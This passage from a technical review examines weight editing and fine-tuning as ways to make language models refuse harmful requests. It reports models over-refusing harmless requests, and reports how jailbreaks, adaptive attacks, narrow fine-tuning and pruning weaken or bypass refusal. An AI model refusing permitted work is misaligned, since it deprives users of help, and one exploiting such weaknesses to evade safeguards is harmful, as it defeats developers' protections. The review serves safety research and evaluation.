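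AlphaEdit failed on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks AlphaEdit's assumption that a change in the weights produces a proportional change in the residual stream. MEMIT, DELMAN and EVA make the same assumption. None of the language models used to test EVA has this rescaling step, so EVA might not work as well on Gemma-2.

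REVIVE, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, takes its protected directions from the weights and needs no sample of text. It can be added to any editing method that changes weights. Let $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the dominant output and input directions of the original matrix. REVIVE takes the proposed change $\Delta W$ and removes everything that reads from or writes to them:

$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_kU_k^T)\,\Delta W\,(I - V_kV_k^T)$$

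In a test with 10,000 edits, made 100 at a time, MEMIT with REVIVE changed 83.45 per cent of the facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. MEMIT alone broke down quickly on the same task. The combination also outperformed PRUNE, and Zhang and colleagues report that the benefits lasted up to 20,000 edits. They again measured general ability with GLUE, so it is less certain that the edited models could still do mathematics or write long answers.

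Ren and colleagues object that even the better editing methods don't produce knowledge that a model can use. After AlphaEdit wrote the whole ZsRE dataset into Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave the new answers 69.5 per cent of the time, but it scored only 8.6 per cent on questions that required reasoning from the new facts and 8.4 per cent on unrelated facts. SCR, which looks up the new facts and puts them in the prompt, did better than every weight edit on these tests, although it slowed the model's responses.

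Ren and colleagues define the score for unrelated facts as the share of answers that stay the same after editing. An unedited model would score 100 per cent by that definition, but their unedited Llama model trained for reasoning scores 15.5, so the test seems to count correct answers instead. AlphaEdit lowered that model's score to 8.0, which is a serious loss but less alarming than a fall from 100 would be.

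They also conclude that weight editing consistently damages core abilities, but their results include an exception. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the reasoning model kept almost all of its mathematical ability, while 100 edits with ROME reduced it nearly to zero. They say their findings are not a wholesale rejection of weight editing.

### Whether fine-tuning does better

Yang and colleagues, who found that editing studies had weakened their fine-tuning baselines, reject the view that fine-tuning is unsuited to editing. Their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference put it as "Wrong pipeline, wrong conclusion." Their own method, LocFT-BF, differs from those baselines in three ways:

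1. **Order.** LocFT-BF goes through the whole dataset several times instead of finishing one fact before starting the next. When Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 facts one by one, success on the first fifth had fallen to about 51 per cent by the end, compared with 96 per cent on the last fifth. With repeated passes, every fifth ended above 96 per cent.
2. **Batches.** Each weight update averages the gradients from several facts. This mainly protects general capability, because the gradient from a single fact is erratic.
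3. **Location.** LocFT-BF trains one MLP matrix in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and one whole layer in Mistral-7B.

In the medical study, LoRA did well with single edits but gave almost no correct answers after 50 to 100 edits in a row. The order of training may also explain this result, because Chen and colleagues trained it on one item at a time.

Yang and colleagues compared LocFT-BF with six editors on 3,000 facts. The table shows four of them on the ZsRE dataset. RLEdit and UltraEdit are recent methods designed for long sequences of edits. "New facts" is the percentage of edits that worked, and "capability" is the average score on five tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.

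| | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Capability | Mistral-7B: new facts | Capability | Qwen2.5-7B: new facts | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 39.6 | 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 59.3 |
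| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 42.7 | 98.9 | 59.1 |

LocFT-BF learned nearly all the facts and lost little capability on any model. It took less than a second per fact, compared with about ten seconds for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. It was weaker on reworded prompts. On CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, the edited Qwen model answered only 11.8 per cent of them correctly, although adding more varied training examples helped.

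In a further test with up to 100,000 facts, LocFT-BF maintained both its success rate and the models' capability. Yang and colleagues compared it in this test only with RLEdit and UltraEdit, which both badly damaged the models beyond 20,000 facts. When they trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 100,000 facts, its capability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

These are strong results, but the comparison favours LocFT-BF in two respects. First, LocFT-BF trains on all the facts together, while the other methods receive them in sequence. Its 100,000 edits were therefore made in one training run rather than successively, and it has to train again on the accumulated set when new facts arrive. Yang and colleagues consider this retraining practical because it is quick. Second, they chose where to train by testing many locations on the same models and on ZsRE. AlphaEdit may have had less suitable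 settings, since it worked well on a smaller Qwen2.5 model in Suresh and Hariharan's tests.

LocFT-BF freezes nearly all the weights, so under the definition used here it is a direct weight edit that uses training. Its results suggest that gradient descent on a well-chosen matrix can work better than calculating the edit with a formula. They don't show that fine-tuning a whole model is safe, and they aren't evidence against changing only a small part of it.

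### What carries over to safety edits

Safety edits usually involve far fewer changes. EVA links 200 harmful requests to a refusal in one calculation, and ROSI and ProFS each make a single set of changes. The collapse seen in long sequences of edits is therefore unlikely, which is consistent with the modest capability losses in their developers' tests. The risk would increase if a developer patched the same model many more than the four times Wang and colleagues tried.

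Safety edits also need to have a broader effect than factual edits. An edit that changes a country's capital should affect little beyond questions about that country, but a safety edit has to affect requests and wording that its developers did not anticipate. Some of the spread that damages a factual edit is therefore useful in a safety edit, and a remedy that blocks it could weaken the protection.

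AlphaEdit illustrates the conflict, because many harmful requests use ordinary words and their keys may therefore lie mostly in the directions it protects. In the two-dimensional example, a harmful key of $(0.98, 0.2)$ would receive only about 4 per cent of the requested change. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 would raise this to 80 per cent, but a harmless input along the rare direction would then receive four times the requested change. No value of $\lambda$ makes the model refuse this harmful request without also affecting unusual harmless ones.

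DELMAN and EVA use one refusal sentence for every harmful word, so their weight changes probably overlap much more than edits for unrelated facts do. This resembles writing the same fact $N$ times. Small effects on an ordinary request would then add up instead of cancelling, and the model would probably start refusing harmless requests before it became less fluent. PRUNE and DeltaEdit might not help, because the overlap they reduce could be the part of the edit that produces refusals. These predictions are based on factual editing, and testing them would require measuring over-refusal after each edit in a long series of safety edits.

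The LocFT-BF results also suggest a fairer baseline for safety studies, namely training a single MLP matrix in batches on a mixture of refusals and ordinary requests. DINM comes close, but it trains on one attack prompt for ten steps. None of the safety comparisons described so far includes the batched baseline, so they can't show whether a formula such as EVA's has any advantage over training the same weights well.

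## Whether fewer harmful answers mean real resistance

A safety classifier may rate degenerate output as safe, so a model that can no longer write a sentence can get an excellent safety score. Dong and colleagues tested how often this happens after a safety edit. They didn't develop either of the editors they tested, so their study is a rare independent check on weight editing for safety.

Researchers edited six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DINM and with FT-M, which trains on similar examples but does not search for a toxic layer. A Gemini model judged whether each answer was safe. A separate program flagged an answer as repetitive if one token dominated it, if the same short sequences filled most of it, or if it ended in a loop. The program ignored milder repetition found in normal writing.

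### Safe scores from broken text

In the first test, the researchers applied DINM with a fairly strong setting and ran 50 attacks from the SafeEdit benchmark. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced little except repetition. In the paper's example, the reply to a jailbreak about hacking a cash machine is "Car. Car. Car. Car." Only Qwen2-7B could still give safe answers without noticeable breakdown.

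Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification: the model scores as safe because its output has broken down. They propose counting repetitive answers as failures along with unsafe ones. For $N$ attacks that draw $U$ unsafe answers and $R$ other answers that are merely repetitive, the two scores are

$$\text{usual defence success} = \frac{N-U}{N}, \qquad \text{stricter score} = \frac{N-U-R}{N}$$

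The table uses invented counts for 100 attacks to show how much this can matter.

| Invented example | Unsafe | Repetitive | Readable and safe | Usual defence success | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Strong edit | 4 | 56 | 40 | 96% | 40% |
| Weaker edit | 20 | 5 | 75 | 80% | 75% |

The strong edit wins on the usual score and loses badly on the stricter one.

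The stricter score matters because a model that answers harmful requests with broken text, such as "Car. Car. Car.", may also break down on harmless questions, and because broken text is no evidence that the model would refuse if it could still write coherently. The score doesn't measure danger, since such a reply gives an attacker no useful information. The study looked for repetition only in replies to harmful requests, so it does not show how often the edited models failed ordinary users. It also did not re-score the answers behind DINM's high original results, and nobody knows how many of those were repetitive.

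Broken text can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) added 50 degenerate outputs to 300 human-labelled answers. The judge marked all 50 as unsafe until the researchers added a check on whether each answer was well formed. Clear refusals and harmful answers that stop halfway both pass that check. Whether broken text makes a model look safer or more dangerous therefore depends on the judge, which is a good reason to report broken answers separately.

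### The trade-off between safety and repetition

The strength of an edit depends mainly on the number of training steps and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, with 1 to 15 steps. On Mistral-7B, high rates removed nearly all unsafe answers but left the model repeating itself. With low rates, unsafe answers fell gradually while repetition rose, and safety stopped improving before the model was well protected.

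The other models followed the same pattern under both editors, except Qwen2-7B, which became repetitive under FT-M but stayed readable under DINM.

The researchers then chose the setting with the fewest failures for each model. The table shows DINM's results with the strong setting from the first test (a learning rate of 0.0005 for ten steps), the setting they chose, and the outcome of a further test of ten edits in a row.

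| Model | Output after the strong edit | Chosen learning rate and steps | Ten edits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Noticeable repetition | 0.0001, 14 steps | Failures fell steadily |
| Llama-3-8B | Almost all repetition | 0.00005, 6 steps | Severe repetition |
| Mistral-7B | Almost all repetition | 0.00005, 2 steps | Severe repetition |
| Ministral-8B | Almost all repetition | 0.00005, 12 steps | Unsafe answers increased |
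| Qwen2-7B | No noticeable repetition | 0.0005, 13 steps | Worse after eight edits |
| Qwen3-8B | Noticeable repetition | 0.0005, 13 steps | Severe repetition |

For the three models that collapsed almost completely, the chosen learning rate was a tenth of the one that caused the collapse. A developer who checks for repetition could therefore avoid the worst of the damage, but the edit would be weaker. Good settings also did not transfer reliably from the 50 attacks used for tuning to a different English test set, where the edits were sometimes substantially less effective.

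### Ten edits in one model

The standard SafeEdit test applies DINM to a fresh copy of the model for every attack, but a developer needs one model that resists all of them. Dong and colleagues therefore edited a single model against ten attacks in turn, testing it on all ten after every edit. If the edits had worked together, the number of failures would have fallen each time.

That happened only with Llama-2-7B. Ministral-8B remained readable, but later edits seemed to undo earlier ones. Qwen2-7B, the most stable model in the first test, improved with the early edits but got worse after the eighth. Mistral-7B broke down even though each edit took only two small steps.

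Ten edits is very few compared with the hundreds or thousands in most studies of factual editing. DINM may be especially vulnerable because it trains on one example at a time, which caused models to forget earlier facts in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Training on all ten attacks together might avoid the problem, but this study did not try it. The study also used only one random order of edits, though a reliable method should not depend on a favorable one.

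The result is consistent with EVA's better performance in a short series of edits. EVA's developers made four edits, each calculated by formula from a group of requests, and their tests did not count repetitive answers separately.

### Edits in nine languages

Dong and colleagues translated 100 attacks from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They edited each model in one language and tested it in that same language, then edited it in English and tested it in the other languages.

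Only Qwen2-7B with DINM improved consistently across languages. DINM worked much less well on the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi. In some languages it made Ministral-8B less safe. FT-M was generally weaker. Edits made in English mostly failed to protect the other languages, except with DINM on Qwen2-7B.

The paper gives the judge's exact counts of unsafe answers out of 100 for Qwen2-7B in English and Chinese, where two human annotators checked the judge.

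| Language of the edit | Language of the test | Before editing | After DINM | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

DINM's protection carried over completely from English to Chinese. FT-M's results are odd, because editing in English made the Chinese answers much safer than editing in Chinese did. The paper reports little evidence that FT-M transfers between languages, yet here it halved the unsafe answers. The paper's main charts also count repetition as failure, so many of the Chinese answers that stopped being harmful may have become repetitive instead.

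### What the study can't settle

With 100 test items, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, and with 50 items about 14. The near-total collapses are much larger than that margin, but small differences between languages are not. The human annotators agreed with the judge at least 95 per cent of the time, but they checked only Qwen2-7B, the model with the least broken text. The detector finds only severe repetition and would miss fluent nonsense.

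Both editors use gradient descent on single examples, so the study does not show whether edits calculated by formula, such as EVA, ROSI and ProFS, cause the same breakdown, though one of the published answers from a ProFS-edited model did repeat itself at length. The study also doesn't include a model with full safety fine-tuning, so it can't show that editing is less reliable than fine-tuning.

### Breakdown and over-refusal after fine-tuning

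Fine-tuned defences can also produce broken text. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, wanted to measure over-refusal with XSTest, but the released circuit-breaker models had trained on it. They therefore retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B without XSTest. The retrained Mistral version answered many of the test's harmless requests with gibberish, which counted as refusal. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* likewise reports that circuit breakers often give answers irrelevant to the question.

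This may be because the training objective disrupts the activations behind harmful text without specifying what the model should write instead. The retain set includes refusals only for models that already refuse, which may have helped Llama-3 more than Mistral.

*X-Boundary* (2025), a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, deliberately converts dangerous text in a reasoning model's chain of thought into gibberish. Separate rules then detect the gibberish, stop the model and show the user a refusal. Such a system could be quite usable as long as harmless requests don't trigger it. The stricter score would therefore be unfair if applied before the rules had acted.

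Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a model only for safe answers to harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising and the answers became very short. The model had learned to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for answering them well, gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness.

Over-refusal is common in models that developers have safety-trained. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight such models on harmful requests and on harmless ones with nearly the same wording. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5 per cent of the harmful requests, but it refused 31.8 per cent of the harmless ones in one test set and 45.1 per cent in the other. The true rates may be lower, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless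 only 65 per cent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B was about as safe but refused only 3.5 and 17.0 per cent, so a model can give few unsafe answers without refusing so many harmless requests.

### Language gaps after fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training also leaves models safer in some languages than in others. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, gave models harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 6 per cent of the requests in English and 54 per cent in Bengali. The gap was small for GPT-4o (4 per cent in English and 8 per cent in Bengali) and reversed for Claude Sonnet 4 (6 per cent in English and 1.5 per cent in Bengali).

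Open models are not always safest in English either. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to one set of English requests but answered 13.7 per cent of the translated versions unsafely, while Llama-3.3-70B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0 per cent in English to 5.3 per cent in translation. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that safety training either has worse side effects for speakers of other languages than for English speakers or leaves them less protected. If a model seems to avoid these side effects, its safety training may simply not be taking effect in those languages, as the paper concludes about Qwen3.

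In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) measured how far fine-tuning in one language carries over to others. They took two Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed and retrained them with DPO on harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives attack success rates for 1,400 test requests in each of 12 European languages. The researchers class six of these, such as German and Spanish, as high-resource, meaning they have plenty of training text, and six, such as Slovenian and Latvian, as low-resource.

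| Training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| DPO in English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| DPO in all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training in English alone restored most of the resistance in every language, a much wider effect than most of the English edits had. It also left average scores on a multilingual version of MMLU almost unchanged. But after English-only training, the larger model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8 per cent of the Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5 per cent after training in all 12 languages.

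After English-only training, the smaller model had low rates of harmful answers, but it also became much less likely to reply in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40 per cent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal counts as safe even if the user can't read it. The comparison between English-only and 12-language training also mixes the effect of language with that of data size, because the 12-language set had 12 times as many examples. Both models had received multilingual safety training before their refusal direction was removed, so DPO may have restored old behaviour rather than taught new behaviour.

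Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, come closest to applying the stricter standard to fine-tuning, because they count invalid answers as successful attacks. They trained models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in those and six other languages. Their own method, MSD, is also a form of fine-tuning. It gives a copy of the model each request in English, and trains the model to match the copy's answers when it sees the same request only in another language. MMMLU is a multilingual exam.

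| | Llama-3-8B: average ASR | Swahili ASR | MMMLU | Qwen3-8B: average ASR | Swahili ASR | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.2% | 69.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| SFT | 8.5% | 50.8% | 17.7% | 17.1% | 96.2% | 59.2% |
| DPO | 8.4% | 53.3% | 41.5% | 19.5% | 94.9% | 65.2% |
| MSD | 2.9% | 6.0% | 46.6% | 9.9% | 63.8% | 66.9% |

SFT and DPO made Llama-3 much safer on average, but more than half of the Swahili attacks still succeeded. SFT also lowered Llama-3's exam score below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, another sign that the baseline was badly run. MSD nearly closed the Swahili gap on Llama-3, so the gap isn't inherent to fine-tuning.

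Qwen3's Swahili result depends heavily on the scoring rule. After MSD, 63.8 per cent of its answers count as failures, but 57.1 points of that are invalid text and only 6.7 are unsafe answers. A study that counted only unsafe answers would have made MSD look very successful. For the other models and languages, Qin and colleagues say that nearly all failures were unsafe answers, so invalid text does not explain Llama-3's high Swahili rates under SFT and DPO.

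Atil and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was less safe than the 14-billion-parameter version in nine of the ten languages on one test set, but seemed much safer in Swahili, with 17.0 per cent unsafe answers compared with 39.5. They left invalid answers out of their rates, so the difference in Swahili may just be because the smaller model wrote less usable Swahili.

### Why old attacks overstate resistance

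Even a readable refusal in the right language says little if the attack was a weak one. Many studies generate jailbreaks against the original model, then reuse the same prompts on the defended version. Let $S_\theta(p)$ be the chance that a prompt $p$ draws a harmful answer from a model with weights $\theta$, and let $p_0$ be the best prompt an attacker found for the original model. After a defence changes the weights to $\theta'$,

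$$S_{\theta'}(p_0) \le \max_p S_{\theta'}(p)$$

The left side is what a test with reused prompts measures. The right side is what an attacker could achieve by starting again.

The gap can be large because the search selected $p_0$ to suit the old weights. Almost any change to those weights, even a random one, could make the prompt less effective. A fall in attack success can therefore reflect both real resistance and a mismatch between the old prompt and the new weights. Testing a random weight change of the same size as a control would help separate the two.

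The inequality holds however the weights changed, so it applies to both fine-tuning and editing, but it can't be used to tell which benefits more from reused attacks. Full fine-tuning changes more weights, but a small edit can alter the output just as much. Real searches rarely find the best possible prompt, so a new attack can occasionally do worse than an old one. With EVA, new attacks did better on four of the five language models.

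Rerunning a standard attack on the defended model is only a minimum test. Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test also needs an attacker who knows how the defence works, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power. Stronger adaptive attacks have defeated several kinds of published defences, including fine-tuned ones, though most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Revisiting JBShield* calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

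The multilingual studies by Dong, Krasnodębska, Qin and their colleagues all used fixed prompts, so even DINM's success on Qwen2-7B shows resistance only to attacks that were not adapted to the edit.

Kim and colleagues ran new GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks against each of their models, and the ranking depended on the attack. A model that had learned to reason about safety through SFT resisted GCG better than one trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, but it resisted PAIR less well. Comparing an edit with fine-tuning under only one of these attacks could just as easily give the wrong ranking.

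## What later changes to a model do to its resistance

Most of the tests described so far attack a model whose weights stay as its developer left them, but models in use keep changing. A company may correct outdated facts, train the model for a new task or remove some of its weights to save memory, usually without thinking about refusal. Such a change can weaken resistance the model already had or undo protection that a weight edit or fine-tuning added.

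### Factual edits

Li and colleagues, whose long sequences of factual edits destroyed general capability, also tracked accuracy on two benchmarks that they class as safety tests. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, and in ToxiGen the model labels statements as hate speech or not. The table shows accuracy on both.

| Edits | Llama-2-7B-chat: TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | Mistral-7B-Instruct: TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
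|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 51.8% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| ROME, 20 | 29.1% | 48.7% | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| ROME, 100 | 29.7% | 51.4% | 28.3% | 52.5% |
| MEMIT, 20 | 30.0% | 50.2% | 39.2% | 49.1% |
| MEMIT, 100 | 24.7% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 58.4% |

The safety scores that Li and colleagues report are poor evidence for or against their conclusion that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. After 100 ROME edits, Llama-2-7B-chat got almost nothing right on MMLU, yet both of its safety scores were within a point of the unedited model's. Mistral's ToxiGen score rose after 100 MEMIT edits, even though its MMLU score was zero. Several other heavily edited models scored exactly 43.33 or 56.67 per cent on ToxiGen. These two figures add up to 100, which suggests that each model gave every statement the same label.

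Neither test involves refusing a request. XSTest is more relevant, and Llama-3-8B's score on it held up until about 5,000 edits in the AlphaEdit reproduction study. A few dozen factual corrections may therefore have little effect on refusal, though this result comes from one model and one editing method.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data, then sent them 330 harmful requests without any jailbreak. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after one pass through the training data.

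| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | – | 0% → 18.8% |

The researchers used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the model's resistance further. More passes through the data did not always do so, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Resistance to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently fell more than in other categories.

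Later studies found the same problem with narrower training data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks succeeded more often after Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were trained on school mathematics, classifying text as positive or negative, or code. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K alone substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

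In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on as few as 100 examples from Alpaca. At that size, with batches of 20 and five passes over the data, full fine-tuning updated the weights only 25 times. They measured attack success on the benchmark from the 2023 paper, again without jailbreaks.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
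| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU after fine-tuning on 100 examples, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. With 5,000 examples, it scored close to guessing. Their learning rate for full fine-tuning was two and a half times the one recommended for Llama-2, and their batches were much smaller. The 2023 paper had already found that harsh settings like these were riskier. LoRA on the same 100 examples left both models slightly safer than before. How much harmless fine-tuning damages refusal therefore depends heavily on how the developer runs it.

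Choosing the fine-tuning data carefully only partly preserves a model's resistance. Some researchers attribute the loss of resistance to a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with refusal. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The attack success rate against Llama was 52.7 per cent with one method and 66.7 per cent with the other, compared with 76.2 per cent for random examples.

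Their own explanation is that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but the last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each block of weights. For $N$ harmful requests $x_i$ with refusals $y_i$, they compute

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^T,\qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

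The largest eigenvalue of $F$ gives the sensitivity along the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's second MLP matrix. For science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold. But the gradients used to compute $F$ tend to grow when the target answer becomes less likely, so the rise may result from the loss of refusal rather than cause it.

Two of Guo and colleagues' other experiments provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Copying the final layer's activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. This result is almost automatic, because only the conversion into token scores comes after the final layer. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals, which they take as a sign that the model's knowledge of harm had survived. But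 a similar opening made the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, refuse nearly everything. Decoding the residual stream layer by layer supports their interpretation better. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose further.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs less memory and computing. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that it can also make a model harder to jailbreak. Their method, WANDA, gives each weight a score:

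$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

$X_j$ contains the values of the $j$-th input over a sample of text. The method removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row, with no training afterwards. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2, so it outranks a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1. Pruning uses a formula to choose which weights to change, but it is not a direct weight edit in the sense used here because it does not target one behaviour.

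Hasan and colleagues pruned the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on 225 harmful tasks inserted into ten jailbreak templates. Llama-2-7B-chat, the safest model to begin with, improved most, with average refusals up by 8.5 per cent. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all, so pruning may only strengthen refusal that a model already has. The benefit for Llama-2 peaked when they removed 20 per cent of the weights, and at 30 per cent the model became less safe than the original.

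The improvement in resistance is unlikely to come from the model producing incoherent text, because Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant or inadequate answers as successful attacks. General capability fell slightly.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | Unpruned | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| GCG attacks that succeeded (of 10) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

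The GCG results do not follow the pattern of the template attacks. Pruning 20 per cent made no difference, 30 per cent stopped every attack, and 40 per cent brought the number of successful attacks back to four. With only ten requests per model, the result at 30 per cent could easily be chance. None of the capability tests measures over-refusal, so the pruned model may simply refuse more requests of every kind.

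Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning makes a model less affected by the story around a harmful request. In the pruned Llama-2, the tokens of the request attended more to one another and less to the jailbreak template. This measure also peaked at 20 per cent pruning, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

Researchers have applied factual edits, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless data to Llama-2-7B-chat, but each study used a different safety test, so the results can't show which change affects refusal most.

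### Whether edits survive later training

The other risk is that further training removes an edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version of the study of edit decay mentioned at the start. It tested this risk in 254 configurations that varied the model, editing method, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning. The edits were factual, not safety edits. The table shows what share of 1,000 edits worked before and after the model was trained on commonsense questions.

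| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but no kind of fine-tuning was consistently more damaging than the others. Full fine-tuning barely affected edits in GPT-J but removed most of those in Llama-2. Edit success rose for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because some edits had been interfering with one another, so that when training removed one, another could start to work.

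For individual edits, the highest loss they report on GPT-J is 25.27 per cent, the share of successful AlphaEdit edits that stopped working after LoRA in a model with 10,000 edits. In the same test, the overall success rate fell from 89.8 to 50.0 per cent. If every edit either works or fails, at least 44 per cent of the successful edits must have stopped working. Either the loss figure and the success rates are based on different ways of scoring an edit, or one of them is wrong.

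AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that because AlphaEdit writes into directions that ordinary inputs do not use, fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without penalty. This explanation seems incomplete. When plain gradient descent trains a matrix, each change has the form $\delta x^T$, where $x$ is an input to that matrix, so the matrix's response stays the same along any direction that no training input uses. Fine-tuning may instead change earlier layers, so that the fact no longer produces the key the edit was written for, or later layers, so that they process the edited value differently.

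Experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this account. They edited Llama-2-7B with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned all the layers, only the edited ones, or only the unedited ones.

| Layers trained | 100 edits: edits that work | New task | 1,000 edits: edits that work | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.2% | 100% | 4.8% |
| All | 98.0% | 81.7% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 65.4% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
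| Other layers only | 72.0% | 80.6% | 60.3% | 72.5% |

They conclude that training either group of layers alone removes more edits than training all of them. But the success rates for training all layers look like a copying error, because they exactly match the paper's main results for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, a variant of LoRA. For Llama-2, with the same editor and the same kind of facts, the main results are 61.0 and 56.9 per cent after DoRA and 66.0 and 52.4 per cent after LoRA. If those are the right figures, training either group alone removes no more edits than training all layers, and may remove slightly fewer.

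Freezing the edited layers did not protect the edits, so a developer who locks the matrix that holds a safety edit can't assume that the edit will keep working. In the study of steering directions written into weights, behaviour could also revert even though later training had hardly changed the edited weights.

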